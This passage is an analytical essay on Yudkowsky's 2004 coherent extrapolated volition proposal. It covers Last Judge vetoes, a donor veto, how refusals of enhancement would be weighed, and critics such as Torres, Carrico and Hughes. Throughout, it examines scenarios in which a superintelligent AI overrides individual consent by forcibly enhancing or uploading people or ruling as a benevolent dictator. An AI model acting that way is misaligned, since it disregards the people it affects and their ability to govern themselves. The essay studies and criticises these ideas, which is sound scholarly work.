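A Last Judge would have even less room to steer. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the predicted outcome once and return a 1 or a 0. The judge couldn't ask for changes, so he couldn't add his own ideals to the plan. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the theory of Friendly AI would require a judge, and he thought one would be hard to set up safely.

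He also doubted whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans of 1800 had seen the year 2000, he wrote, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea. A judge from 1800 could easily have been wrong to reject that future. A more tolerant judge is less likely to make this mistake but more likely to approve a real disaster. The programmers' values also affect whom they consider tolerant. For example, a team of transhumanists would probably not appoint someone who was horrified by the thought of living forever.

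The judge would also know that saying no might not keep anyone safe. Hibbard had pointed out that if Yudkowsky's AI shut itself down, other people could still build their own. A judge who believed this might approve a future he disliked because he expected the next AI to kill everyone.

### Paying to argue about the outcome

Yudkowsky thought that arguing about what extrapolated humanity would want was "great fun, and useless, and distracting". As an experiment, he banned it on SL4 for anyone who hadn't donated to the Singularity Institute. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought one month, $200 bought one year, and $1,000 bought "a free pass until the Singularity". Past donations counted towards the total. Members could still discuss the technical side or point out problems for free, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation as a problem.

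Yudkowsky said he banned speculation about the outcome because it was a distraction, but the ban could also have helped to keep the design neutral. People who spend a lot of time debating whether the AI will abolish death may start to prefer designs that would. However, people often find flaws in a procedure by imagining what it would produce. Rovner's worry about coercion was both a speculation about the outcome and a serious objection, and under the new rule Yudkowsky would have decided whether to treat it as one or the other.

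The exemption for donors favoured people who already supported the Institute, who were probably the most likely to share its outlook. The Institute wanted the money, and Emerson's May bulletin announced a challenge grant and listed recent donors. Still, the policy regulated conversation on only one mailing list, and donating gave nobody an extra vote in the extrapolation.

### What the programmers still decide

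Yudkowsky acknowledged that these precautions did not remove the programmers' influence. He wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He added that the programmers' choices might have a huge effect on humanity's destiny, but so might a bird chirping outside their window or a few lines from an anime.

The bird is a poor comparison because its effects, like those of the dice, are unpredictable and favour nobody in particular, while a designer's assumptions can push everyone the same way. If Yudkowsky's definition of "thinking faster" includes extra neurons, for example, the AI would add them to its models of all six billion people.

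The programmers also decide whom the AI counts. It starts by counting the people alive at the time, who may then extend the vote to chimpanzees in the next round. A traditionalist may feel that her ancestors have a claim on how people live, but those ancestors get a vote only if the living give them one.

Humanity also gets no say in whether the AI is built. In the notice published by the Foresight Institute (2004), Yudkowsky joked that he would take silence for consent. His serious argument was that somebody would soon build a superintelligence anyway, and that the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". If he was right, declining to build a better AI would also have decided everyone's future. But his argument depends on a prediction about technology, and people who doubt that prediction have no way to stop him.

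People who disagree with Yudkowsky might still get their way after he switches the AI on. In his June 2004 message to Ames, he wrote that extrapolated humanity could choose code that isn't a Friendly AI, and the essay also allows extrapolated humanity to shut the whole thing down. However, the AI would count people's objections only as far as they survived extrapolation.

Yudkowsky had little faith in asking people beforehand. In May 2003, he told SL4 that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that people acting on the voters' indignation lacked the humility to survive the Singularity. Hibbard thought that if people followed the essay's advice to ignore politics, the only path to safety was for the Institute to build AI before anyone else. But he predicted that a campaign to stop others from building it would probably fail, because voters would benefit so much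 from more intelligent machines. Voters might therefore have supported building AI, though not necessarily Yudkowsky's.

### A veto for the Institute's donors

In December 2010, a participant in an online discussion called the plan to extrapolate all of humanity scary, because he had no good reason to be confident that he or the people he cared about would survive it. Yudkowsky replied that Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute (SIAI), usually raised such concerns there. He added that, besides the Last Judge, he had been "looking favorably on" a veto for "a coherent extrapolated superposition of SIAI donors weighted by percentage of income donated". Someone who replied to this comment called him "Yu'El" and recalled his recorded conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which confirms that the comment is Yudkowsky's.

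The AI would extrapolate the donors as a group, and the group could veto the whole process once but not control its details. Counting the share of income that people gave, rather than the amount, would keep the rich from dominating. The Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. If votes had been based on dollars, Thiel would have had more than a third of that year's votes. Another participant pointed out that counting percentages might encourage people to lower their incomes.

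Yudkowsky saw that the main extrapolation might aim for a plan just good enough to escape the veto, and said he would have to amend the procedure to prevent this. A veto can therefore give the donors much more than one bit of influence over the result. If the AI can predict what they would reject, it may change its plans to suit them, even if they never use the veto.

Such a veto would undermine the claim that everyone has an equal say. A donor would have one vote as a member of humanity and another in the group that could overrule humanity. In 2004 Yudkowsky strongly disliked giving extra weight even to wise and kind people, and donors would qualify only by having supported the Institute. They couldn't use the veto to impose enhancement on anyone, but they could block a future in which humanity decided against enhancement.

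The idea does not appear in the 2004 text, and Yudkowsky said in 2010 that nobody had formally written it up. It therefore counts against his later thinking more than against the original proposal. It also fails the test he set in 2004, since he almost certainly would not have advised al-Qaeda's programmers to give al-Qaeda's donors a veto.

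## What the text offers people who refuse enhancement

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought anyone should be able to refuse enhancement just by saying no. By 2004 he was no longer willing to build that right into the AI. Humanity as a whole would decide, and a person's refusal would be one consideration. The essay describes several rules that would help dissenters, but two days after writing them Yudkowsky decided the AI might not start with them.

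### Why he gave up individual consent

Yudkowsky told the Extropians list in March 2001 that "Consent - volition - is everything." Robert Bradbury had asked whether someone who runs a simulated copy of himself could later take back whatever the copy had become. Yudkowsky said no, because the copy is a citizen from the moment it exists, and added that nobody could create a mind weak enough to boss around. That August, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute explained to another member what this meant for enhancement. Under the Sysop, "No one is forced to modify their mind", and people could do whatever they liked except interfere with the unwilling.

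In the 2004 text, Yudkowsky says that he "used to be a 'protected memory' libertarian" who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. The phrase presumably comes from computing, where an operating system can stop one program from altering another's memory. He had since "learned more, thought longer", and was no longer sure. Those words nearly match the wording of his own extrapolation procedure, so he may have expected other libertarians to change their minds similarly. He now thought that if people could never affect each other without permission, much of human nature would disappear, including parts he considered humane.

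Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for starting with a collective decision. If each person's extrapolated volition governed only that person, the programmers would first have to settle who counts as an individual and what happens when individuals affect one another. Nobody could correct mistakes in these rules afterwards, because each volition would control only its own share of the world. A collective procedure could revise its rules, and could also choose to give everyone complete control over their own lives. Yudkowsky called this route from collective to individual control a "one-way hatch", and said he would have recommended the individual procedure if the hatch had opened in the other direction.

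Individuals could perhaps change bad ground rules by unanimous agreement, but a single holdout could prevent this, and infants couldn't agree to anything. In 2001 Atkins had described another way out, in which people would convince the Sysop that getting rid of it was the most Friendly thing to do. That works only if the AI has some idea of what is good for everyone, and a purely individual procedure wouldn't give it one. So Yudkowsky was probably right that the individual procedure is harder to correct.

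But a collective can also make changes it cannot undo. If extrapolated humanity decided to enhance everybody by force, the people who had objected might no longer want to, and a later vote could approve the policy unanimously. For someone who refuses enhancement, this is the more worrying one-way hatch, and starting with a collective procedure leaves it open.

Yudkowsky knew he might regret the choice himself. He imagined discovering that he was one of the 5 per cent of people whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free humanity. "The hell with it," he wrote, reasoning that this was still better than being dead.

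### Rovner's objection

That remark made Christian Rovner uncomfortable, as did Yudkowsky's admission that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent or make sure they grew up selfish too. A majority that can shape the minority's character can presumably also decide to enhance them.

Yudkowsky thought Rovner was uncomfortable because Rovner believed in inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. He argued that an AI could find such a right only in the minds of people who believe in it, and that if most of extrapolated humanity doesn't, the majority might win. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky pointed out that this would fix the individual procedure in advance.

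Rovner protested that libertarians don't impose their will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and say, "I won't impose my libertarianism on humankind." Rovner decided that imposing libertarianism meant making people live in a society where they couldn't force their will on others, and he evidently didn't think that was much of an imposition.

Rovner had a point. A rule against altering people without their consent restricts people who want to alter others, but it doesn't alter their own minds. Without the rule, someone may lose the mind she was trying to protect. In his reply, Yudkowsky treats these impositions as equally serious, which is hard to accept when a competent adult has refused.

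A programmer could also write a much narrower rule than pure libertarianism, one that forbids the AI to change a competent adult's mind over her objection and leaves everything else to the collective. Yudkowsky would probably have answered that he could not trust himself to define "competent" or "change", and both would be hard to define. If a new medicine restores someone's memory, for example, it isn't obvious whether the medicine has changed her mind or repaired it. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, but he defended the design as moral caution because he didn't know whether libertarianism was correct.

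### Weighing a yes against a no

The essay gives minorities some protection against a simple majority. Yudkowsky says that agreement counts for more when many people share it, when they feel strongly or hold a settled philosophy, and when their wishes are clear and predictable. It counts for less when others oppose it, though muddled opposition has less effect. He also wanted it to be easier to block an agreement than to create one. In his example, a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

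He gives no formula, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that strength and clarity each run from 0 to 1, and that the force of a group's wish is

force = share of humanity × strength × clarity.

Give the 60 per cent a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, and the 10 per cent a strength of 0.9 and a clarity of 1. The other 30 per cent have no preference. The majority's force is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, and the minority's is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, so the minority already has more. To make blocking easier, count opposition twice:

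balance = support − 2 × opposition.

The AI acts only if the balance is above zero. In the case of enhancement, the 60 per cent could be people mildly in favour of it and the 10 per cent people who refuse it.

| What the AI would do | Support | Opposition | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhance everyone | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.12 | It leaves people as they are |
| Offer enhancement to anyone who wants it, when only a tenth of the refusers mind | 0.06 | 0.009 | +0.042 | It makes the offer |
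| Offer enhancement to anyone who wants it, when all the refusers mind | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.12 | It makes no offer |
| Stop people from enhancing themselves | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.03 | It doesn't interfere |

With these weights, the refusers can block compulsory enhancement. They can also stop the AI from offering enhancement to other people, if they care about that as much as about their own bodies. More's principle of Self-Direction would let them decide only for themselves. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the weight of an objection depends on how strongly people object and how clearly they think, regardless of whose life it concerns.

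The ban on self-enhancement fails only narrowly. If opposition counted once instead of twice, the ban's balance would be +0.03 and the AI would enforce it. Yudkowsky also thought that preventing something should require less agreement than making something specific happen, and this lower threshold might be enough for the ban to pass.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI needs more agreement to steer humanity into a narrower "slice" of the possible future. This rule usually helps people who refuse enhancement. Compulsory enhancement is a narrow slice because it requires everyone to be altered, while permission leaves room for both enhanced and unenhanced people. If only very distant versions of humanity wanted compulsion, the AI would give that wish even less weight.

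The refusers' protection nonetheless depends on the majority staying lukewarm. If the strength and clarity of the majority's wish both rose to 0.6, its force would be 0.216, more than twice the minority's 0.09, and the AI would enhance everyone. Extrapolation could easily have this effect, because people who know more and think longer should be less muddled. It could also weaken the minority if some refused because of a factual mistake.

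The majority might want to force enhancement on people who refuse it because they thought unenhanced people were dangerous. In December 2001 Yudkowsky considered a future in which everyone has unrestricted technology, including people who have refused intelligence enhancement and kept their original emotions. He thought this might be perfectly safe, and that if it wasn't, a rule against hurting anyone without consent would be enough, whether a mind or something more like a law of physics enforced it. A majority that accepted this would not need to change the refusers, because it could restrict what they did to others.

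Direct voting would return once people's decisions roughly matched their volitions, and Yudkowsky liked that this needed no special rule. Even before then, a person's present decision would have some weight, though it might be overridden if her future self would "predictably shriek in horror".

Someone who declines enhancement may benefit less from the return to voting. If the AI's model of her thinks with extra neurons and she doesn't, her decisions may never come close to her extrapolated volition, however much she learns. She could wait a long time if people got the vote one by one, but Yudkowsky didn't say whether they would get it that way or all together.

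### When refusing means dying

A man of eighty might understand what uploading is, turn it down, and also refuse any treatment for ageing. Members of the Extropians list had argued about such refusals in 1997 and 2002. Under the 2004 rules, he can say "stop" to anyone who wants to treat him, but a later version of him might also say "stop" because he is about to die.

Yudkowsky wanted distant selves to have "a strong ability to say 'Wait! Stop! You're going to predictably regret that!'" If the man dies, he will never regret his refusal, but the AI can model what he would think if he lived another fifty years. That older self might be very glad to be alive and appalled that he refused. Under the rule that distant warnings should be trusted more than distant recommendations, this objection could count heavily against his refusal.

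One weakness in the argument for overriding him is that the AI would have to do more than stop something from happening. If he were about to drink poison he had mistaken for water, the AI could take away the glass. To save him from old age, it would have to repair his body or copy his brain, and he has refused both. That looks like a specific positive act, which should need much more agreement. But almost any act can be described as preventing its opposite, and an AI that treated uploading as "preventing death" would avoid the stricter standard.

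Yudkowsky's slices help a little here, because avoiding the man's death rules out only one outcome, whereas uploading him picks out a particular one. The AI would therefore have a reason to look for a less drastic remedy, such as repairing his heart and leaving his mind alone. It might also keep a scan of him in case he died, as Samantha Atkins had suggested in 2002, though he could reasonably object to the scan or the repair too.

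The AI extrapolates what humanity would decide, so it would probably choose a general policy about people like him. Yudkowsky says the procedure takes into account both "our wish to live, and our wish for freedom", but he doesn't say which should prevail when someone's freedom leads to his death. Most people surely want to live, but many of them may also want to decide when to stop living, so a majority that valued life would not necessarily vote to rescue him.

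### Rules the AI might not start with

Yudkowsky moved the rules about agreement and influence, among others, to the Nice Place to Live, so the AI might start without the protections in the worked example.

Yudkowsky made the change because rules that favour blocking also make the programmers' mistakes harder to fix. If the first version of the AI gave too much weight to conclusions that people reach only with extra neurons, most of humanity might want to correct this, but a small group that liked the results could prevent it. He therefore wanted a "sufficiently strong win" to be able to replace the initial dynamic entirely.

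This is a sensible reason, and people who refuse enhancement could benefit from such a correction themselves. But it also means that a large enough majority can overrule them in two steps, first by replacing the rule that lets a determined minority block a decision, and then by making enhancement compulsory under the new rule. The lukewarm 60 per cent in the example would probably not count as a strong win, though a determined 80 per cent might. Yudkowsky didn't say where the threshold was.

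The minority would still have some protection. If humanity doesn't agree on anything, the AI should do nothing. Yudkowsky also expected the successor to the initial dynamic to include a Bill of Rights, which humanity might never be able to repeal. A permanent right to remain unenhanced would give refusers more security than any weighting of votes. All this depends on what extrapolated humanity wants, so refusers have reason to hope for these protections but no guarantee of them.

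In the essay's answer about how volitions come to agree, Yudkowsky says he would not object to an initial dynamic in which the AI extrapolated until people's medium-distance wishes agreed with each other and didn't conflict with "long-distance vetoes". So at least one sort of veto might return, but it would belong to the versions of people who are hardest for us to understand, some of whom might be Powers. It would help a person who refuses enhancement only if those distant selves took her side.

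In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, a refusal of enhancement has no fixed force until extrapolated humanity decides to give it some. His 2001 proposal offered considerably more protection, though no absolute guarantee, since a refusal under the Sysop stood unless the AI found a reason to think differently.

### Forced uploading, infants and a friend who says no

In his list of future shocks, Yudkowsky writes, "Maybe everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not." The list also includes the legalization of rape, so he can hardly have been recommending everything on it. He evidently expected readers to find forced uploading horrifying, which is some evidence that he thought refusal was important.

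But Yudkowsky used the list to argue that horror is a poor guide. He wrote that something about the future will horrify us, and that this "is guaranteed because things will get better." If so, a woman's horror at being uploaded wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. The programmers or a Last Judge could still turn the AI off if the predicted outcome included forced uploading, but his argument gave them a reason to distrust their revulsion. He also wrote, "If we scream, the rules change," which is more reassuring, since people uploaded by force would certainly scream. It is less reassuring if the AI predicts that they will be grateful an hour later.

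Yudkowsky also discussed infants, who cannot consent. A six-month-old doesn't know that she is supposed to become an adult human. That idea comes from her genes and her parents. Yudkowsky feared that an AI extrapolating only her own volition might turn her into a sort of super-infant, more powerful but no longer on the way to becoming a human adult. He also worried that people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might lack the mental complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue.

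In the infant's case, the collective procedure protects ordinary human development from a strange form of enhancement. Most people would want the baby to grow up, and their wishes count even though she doesn't share them. Under an individual procedure, her parents would have no say unless something in her own extrapolated volition gave them one. This is probably Yudkowsky's best example of why consent can't settle every question, and it has nothing to do with making people posthuman.

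The same reasoning could be used against an adult. Yudkowsky suggested that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. This is close to what we do now, and few people would object. But extrapolated humanity would choose the minimum, and if that were above the intelligence of present-day adults, a woman who refused enhancement would be in the same position as a six-year-old who refuses to grow up. Yudkowsky doesn't propose this, but nothing in the initial dynamic rules it out.

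His advice to humanity after the Singularity, "Take it sloooow", would help her only in part. It would give her time to think, and a cautious society is less likely to enhance everyone at once. But the advice concerns only pace, and a majority could still compel enhancement slowly. He also gave it while explaining to Rovner why he no longer wanted to forbid every touch without consent. Requiring universal consent would itself drastically change how people live, so his caution about changing human nature was partly an argument against an absolute right to refuse.

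Yudkowsky thought an informed refusal should be final between humans. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A friend should extrapolate Fred's volition only as far as Fred would readily agree, because people are bad at predicting each other's volitions and too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky recognized exceptions, such as parents and children. He had defended the same rule in 1997 as a protection against human nature. In both years he thought that a much greater mind might not need it, and in 2004 he wrote that "different precautions apply" to genies and humans.

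Yudkowsky gave the example of a genie that warns Fred about a dangerous wish, then grants it because Fred insists. He saw little moral distinction between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. But Fred asks the genie to act, and its power kills him, whereas a woman who refuses enhancement is asking it to leave her alone. Unless she will die without its help, the example gives no reason to overrule her.

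The friend also has to explain himself before Fred's answer can decide the matter. In his reply to Philip Sutton, Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. So if the AI overruled the woman's refusal, she might never hear the argument that had persuaded her extrapolated self.

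## Critics of the transhumanist inheritance and the replies to them

In 2010 James Hughes argued that the AI in Yudkowsky's 2004 text would be a dictator, even if a kind one. Other critics, such as Émile Torres and Dale Carrico, mostly attack the movement Yudkowsky came from rather than the text. They accuse it of wanting to replace human beings, or of giving a machine the role that religious people give God. A critic can be right about transhumanists and still be wrong about what the AI would do, so each charge has to be checked against the procedure the text describes.

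### Replacing human beings

The philosopher Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL" in 2023. According to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe. The Rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

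In the abstract of their paper, posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres ask why so many researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could handle any intellectual task. They trace the values behind this goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and think many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the pursuit of AGI.

Eugenicists ranked people and wanted the supposedly better ones to shape the future, but Yudkowsky's 2004 text has no such ranking. Although he remarked in it that "half the people are below average", he gave everyone the same vote and disliked the idea of extra votes for the wise. He had thought about the association with eugenics much earlier. A popular history, *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, quotes him at seventeen complaining that people who call themselves geniuses and talk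 about evolution usually go on to "Nazioid" claims about a new race. At most, the procedure retains from eugenics the assumption that greater intelligence improves everybody's judgement.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on where transhumanist ideas came from. They say engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. This is a serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition. Testing requires a known standard, such as the load a bridge must carry, and nobody can compare the AI's answer with what humanity would decide if it knew more and thought faster, because those improved people don't exist. A Last Judge could reject an outcome that looked horrible, but couldn't tell whether a pleasant-looking one was what extrapolated humanity would have chosen.

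Torres has since applied the charge to Yudkowsky by name. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it does so without leaving successors. Torres argues that many people who say they oppose human extinction oppose only the final kind, because they count posthumans as human. As an example, Torres quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun.

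Torres (2025) used the quotation again that October in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares from that year. The review adds that Yudkowsky insists this is not the trade-off we face. The July article omits this, which makes a hypothetical remark sound like a plan. The remark is still startling and hard to reconcile with letting humanity decide, since most people would surely refuse to be sacrificed. But his willingness would count as one vote among billions under the 2004 procedure.

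The review quotes other remarks that are closer to a forecast. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the replacement wouldn't be better. In another conversation, he imagined a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers powered by the Sun, and said that perhaps people would be sentimental enough to clear the humans off the Earth and keep it as a park. Torres takes this to mean that our species would be eliminated. In the quoted remark, Yudkowsky doesn't say where the humans would go, and he may have wanted to save the planet from being taken apart for its matter. Even so, people who refused to upload would have to leave Earth, though in 2001 he wanted them to have it.

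Yudkowsky's remarks about children are more troubling. He saw the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth with "no brain upgrades". But he doubted whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a disabled child.

If extrapolated humanity agreed with him, the AI could leave every living person unchanged and still prevent the birth of any more ordinary children. *Homo sapiens* would then last only as long as the people already alive. The 2004 text gives the unborn no vote, so whether more ordinary children were born would depend on how strongly the living wanted them. This is a better argument against the proposal than anything in Torres's two articles, neither of which mentions coherent extrapolated volition. It shows that the procedure permits replacement, but not that replacement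 is its purpose.

The acronym has also drawn objections from the left. Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and Bungacast interviewed them about what is wrong with the term in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" seems too harsh, because the links between these groups are public and several of the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But Hughes is a good reason to be careful about grouping these movements together, since he is a transhumanist and has attacked coherent extrapolated volition more directly than Torres has.

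### Treating disagreement as a mistake

Carrico, a rhetorician, criticised transhumanists for years on his blog. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he called Yudkowsky a "would-be Singularitarian guru" and complained that transhumanists and Singularitarians prefer technocratic elites to democratic debate. In another post that day, he wrote that they pick an idealised outcome and try to impose it unilaterally, whereas a real future comes out of the struggles of many different people.

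Carrico developed the point in comments on *A Superlative Schema* (2007). He wrote that ideologies begin by recognising that politics is a struggle among people with different stakes, but "dream of overcoming" this plurality in one vision. A reader objected that we can't avoid relying on a picture of the future. The reader argued that if today's children might live for a thousand healthy years and today's fifty-year-olds won't, saving a five-year-old gains far more than we usually suppose. Carrico accepted the need for foresight, but wanted several scenarios that reflected different perspectives. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to do something similar by leaving options open when humanity's choice is unpredictable.

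None of these three posts discusses coherent extrapolated volition, but Carrico's objection could be raised against the word "coherent." When readers asked how people's volitions would come to agree, Yudkowsky listed four possible sources of disagreement: different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wish we were, and decisions we wouldn't want the AI to count. The AI can remove all four by improving its model of the person. The list omits the people Carrico thought politics was for, who know the same facts, reason equally well, endorse their own desires and still want different things.

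Yudkowsky also argued that love adds up and hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, he wrote, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the photons in a laser. We can check this with a simple sum, which he did not give. Two groups have *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> members, who each want their own group to flourish (+1) and the other to suffer (−1). Another *g* people want both groups to flourish. The totals are

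support for the first group = *n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> + *g*

support for the second group = *n*<sub>2</sub> − *n*<sub>1</sub> + *g*

If the groups are the same size, the hatreds cancel and the Gandhis (*g*) decide the result, as Yudkowsky hoped. But with 60 people in one group, 30 in the other and 10 Gandhis, the totals are 40 for the larger group and −20 for the smaller, so the smaller group suffers. One of his examples is India and Pakistan, and India has several times as many people. The smaller group's strong objection might still block the harm, but Yudkowsky's initial dynamic no longer included the rules that favour such blocking. He was probably relying on extrapolation to reduce the hatred first.

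Carrico's charge is partly right, because Yudkowsky did expect much disagreement to disappear as people improved. But he did not want the AI to manufacture agreement. He also accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, a result that an ideologue in Carrico's sense would not have planned for.

Hughes (2010) makes the political objection to the 2004 text directly in *Problems of Transhumanism*. He describes a split among Enlightenment thinkers between those who, like John Stuart Mill, thought people usually know their own interests best and those who hoped an enlightened monarch would give people what they needed. He found the same split among transhumanists. In 2005 and 2007 surveys, a third of the World Transhumanist Association members who replied would not say that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing political system.

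Hughes grouped Yudkowsky with the monarchists. He thought that Yudkowsky's 2004 text showed him unconsciously echoing Marxist-Leninist theory, in which ordinary people suffer from "false consciousness" and the Party knows what they really want. As evidence, he quoted Yudkowsky's reply to Philip Sutton about the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition.

Hughes quoted only the first half of Yudkowsky's statement. Yudkowsky goes on to deny that the result has any moral authority, which a Leninist would not have done for the Party, and says it "sorta reflects humanity in an odd but useful way". Hughes also relied on a summary by Kaj Sotala, whose *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007) defended Yudkowsky's ideas. In the passage Hughes quotes, Sotala writes that the AI would gradually direct humanity towards the "ideal state". This gives the AI a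 stronger reason to change people than Yudkowsky's procedure does, because his procedure uses improved people as advisers.

The missing half still leaves part of the criticism unanswered. A citizen who thinks the government is wrong can help vote it out, but a person who disagrees with the AI can't act on her opinion until direct voting returns. Hughes also quotes Michael Anissimov's 2007 reply to people who feared the AI's power. Anissimov argued that power corrupts humans because evolution made us reward allies and punish enemies, and that programmers could build an AI without selfish motives. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a greedy ruler, but it doesn't address the possibility that an unselfish AI could be mistaken or that people may want to govern themselves.

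Hughes thought that cognitive enhancement, AI assistants and electronic communication would strengthen democracy by helping ordinary citizens understand and pursue their interests. Like Yudkowsky, he expected better-informed people to decide better. But Hughes wanted to improve the actual voters, so his plan depends more on real enhancement than Yudkowsky's does. It is also slower. Hughes admitted that he would be tempted by an enlightened despot if he could convince himself there was no other way forward, and Yudkowsky thought humanity was in roughly that position.

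Carrico and Hughes both accused the Singularitarians of slighting democracy, but they disagreed about whether a transhumanist could be a good democrat. Carrico did not think Hughes's politics made much difference. In *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), he mocked democratic transhumanism as a "presumably more progressive Robot Cult".

### A faith in salvation

In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker describes Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence and life in space as a faith in technological salvation. Carrico had drawn up a table of such beliefs in 2007, matching God's omniscience with superintelligence, omnipotence with greatly extended powers and lifespans, and omnibenevolence with unlimited abundance. He thought people who would never admit to wanting a god got their passion for technology from these religious ideas.

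Hughes had made a similar charge in a draft of his paper on transhumanist politics, and Yudkowsky answered it on the Extropians list on 6 January 2002. Hughes had written that "the roots of the Singularity idea" lay in a millenarian impulse, the old hope that the present world would suddenly end and a perfect one begin. Yudkowsky checked the paper Hughes cited and said it contained no evidence for this. He argued that critics must show why the technical arguments for the Singularity fail before they look for a religious motive. People told stories about winged angels long before the Wright brothers, but the stories did not stop the aeroplane from flying. He also disputed Hughes's claim that the Singularity required no collective action, pointing to the work of the Singularity Institute.

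By March 2002, Hughes had changed the passage to say that belief in the Singularity is "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among millenarian movements, and that its popularity is also partly due to the appeal of apocalypse and redemption. This is a much better claim because it explains why people like the idea without assuming it is false. Yudkowsky's message may have prompted the change, but Hughes kept the phrase "techno-Rapture" and the remark about collective action.

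In the 2004 text, Yudkowsky tried to avoid building a god. He thought it an advantage of his proposal that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god". He wrote that imaginary gods give people orders and demand allegiance, whereas we need something that "will shut up and help". He added in brackets, however, that a god was better than being dead, and that "Applied Theology", his joking name for an apparently serious fallback, was still an option if extrapolated volition didn't work.

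The comparison with religion is most useful as a warning about forecasts, because people who long for something tend to expect it soon. In the Truthdig review, Torres lists several of Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including that his own Institute would build a superintelligence in about 2008 or 2010. These failures are a good reason to distrust his dates, but they are little evidence about whether coherent extrapolated volition is a sound procedure. Carrico's suggestion that superintelligence is a secular miracle has also become much harder to defend as AI has improved.

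### Histories of the movement

Judging the proposal by its ancestry depends on where transhumanism came from, and writers disagree about that. Bostrom, a participant in the movement, writes that transhumanism "has roots in rational humanism", and cites Condorcet's speculations about medicine lengthening human life. Gebru and Torres begin its history with the eugenicists. Julian Huxley belongs to both histories because he gave transhumanism its name and was a leading figure in Britain's Eugenics Society.

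The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology reviews anthropologists' studies of transhumanists. It describes transhumanism as mainly an American, secular and scientific project, and criticises its picture of posthumanity for being built around particular racialised forms of life. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) connects the movement with advanced capitalism. Though a critic, he talked to Hughes and to Natasha Vita-More, an artist and leading Extropian, while working on the book.

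The political theorist Apolline Taillandier reads transhumanists' own writings as competing stories about how the future will arrive, which makes it harder to attribute one plan to all of them. The journalist Jon Evans describes more continuity in *Extropia's Children* (2022), in which ideas and people from the Extropians list reappear among the Rationalists and effective altruists. Both accounts can be right, since the same people stayed in touch for decades and changed their minds about what to do.

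### What ancestry can tell us

An idea's origin can't make it false, but it can be evidence about parts of a plan that we can't inspect. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a team will, without noticing, define "thinking faster" in a way that favours enhancement. The odds are 1 to 4. Now we learn that the team are transhumanists, and we judge this three times as likely if the definition is biased as if it is fair. The new odds are

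(1/4) × 3 = 3/4,

which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the suspicion they represent is reasonable. If the team then publishes the definition, we can read it and find out whether it is biased, and their ancestry tells us almost nothing more.

The 2004 essay gives everybody one vote and doesn't instruct the AI to enhance anyone, so a critic who infers such an instruction from Yudkowsky's past is wrong. But the essay contains no code, so somebody would still have to decide how many neurons to add to the model of Fred, which social influences to leave out and whom to appoint as Last Judge. The proposal's transhumanist origins are good evidence about those decisions, because people tend to choose what seems normal to their friends. This strengthens the worry that enhanced judges would favour enhancement.

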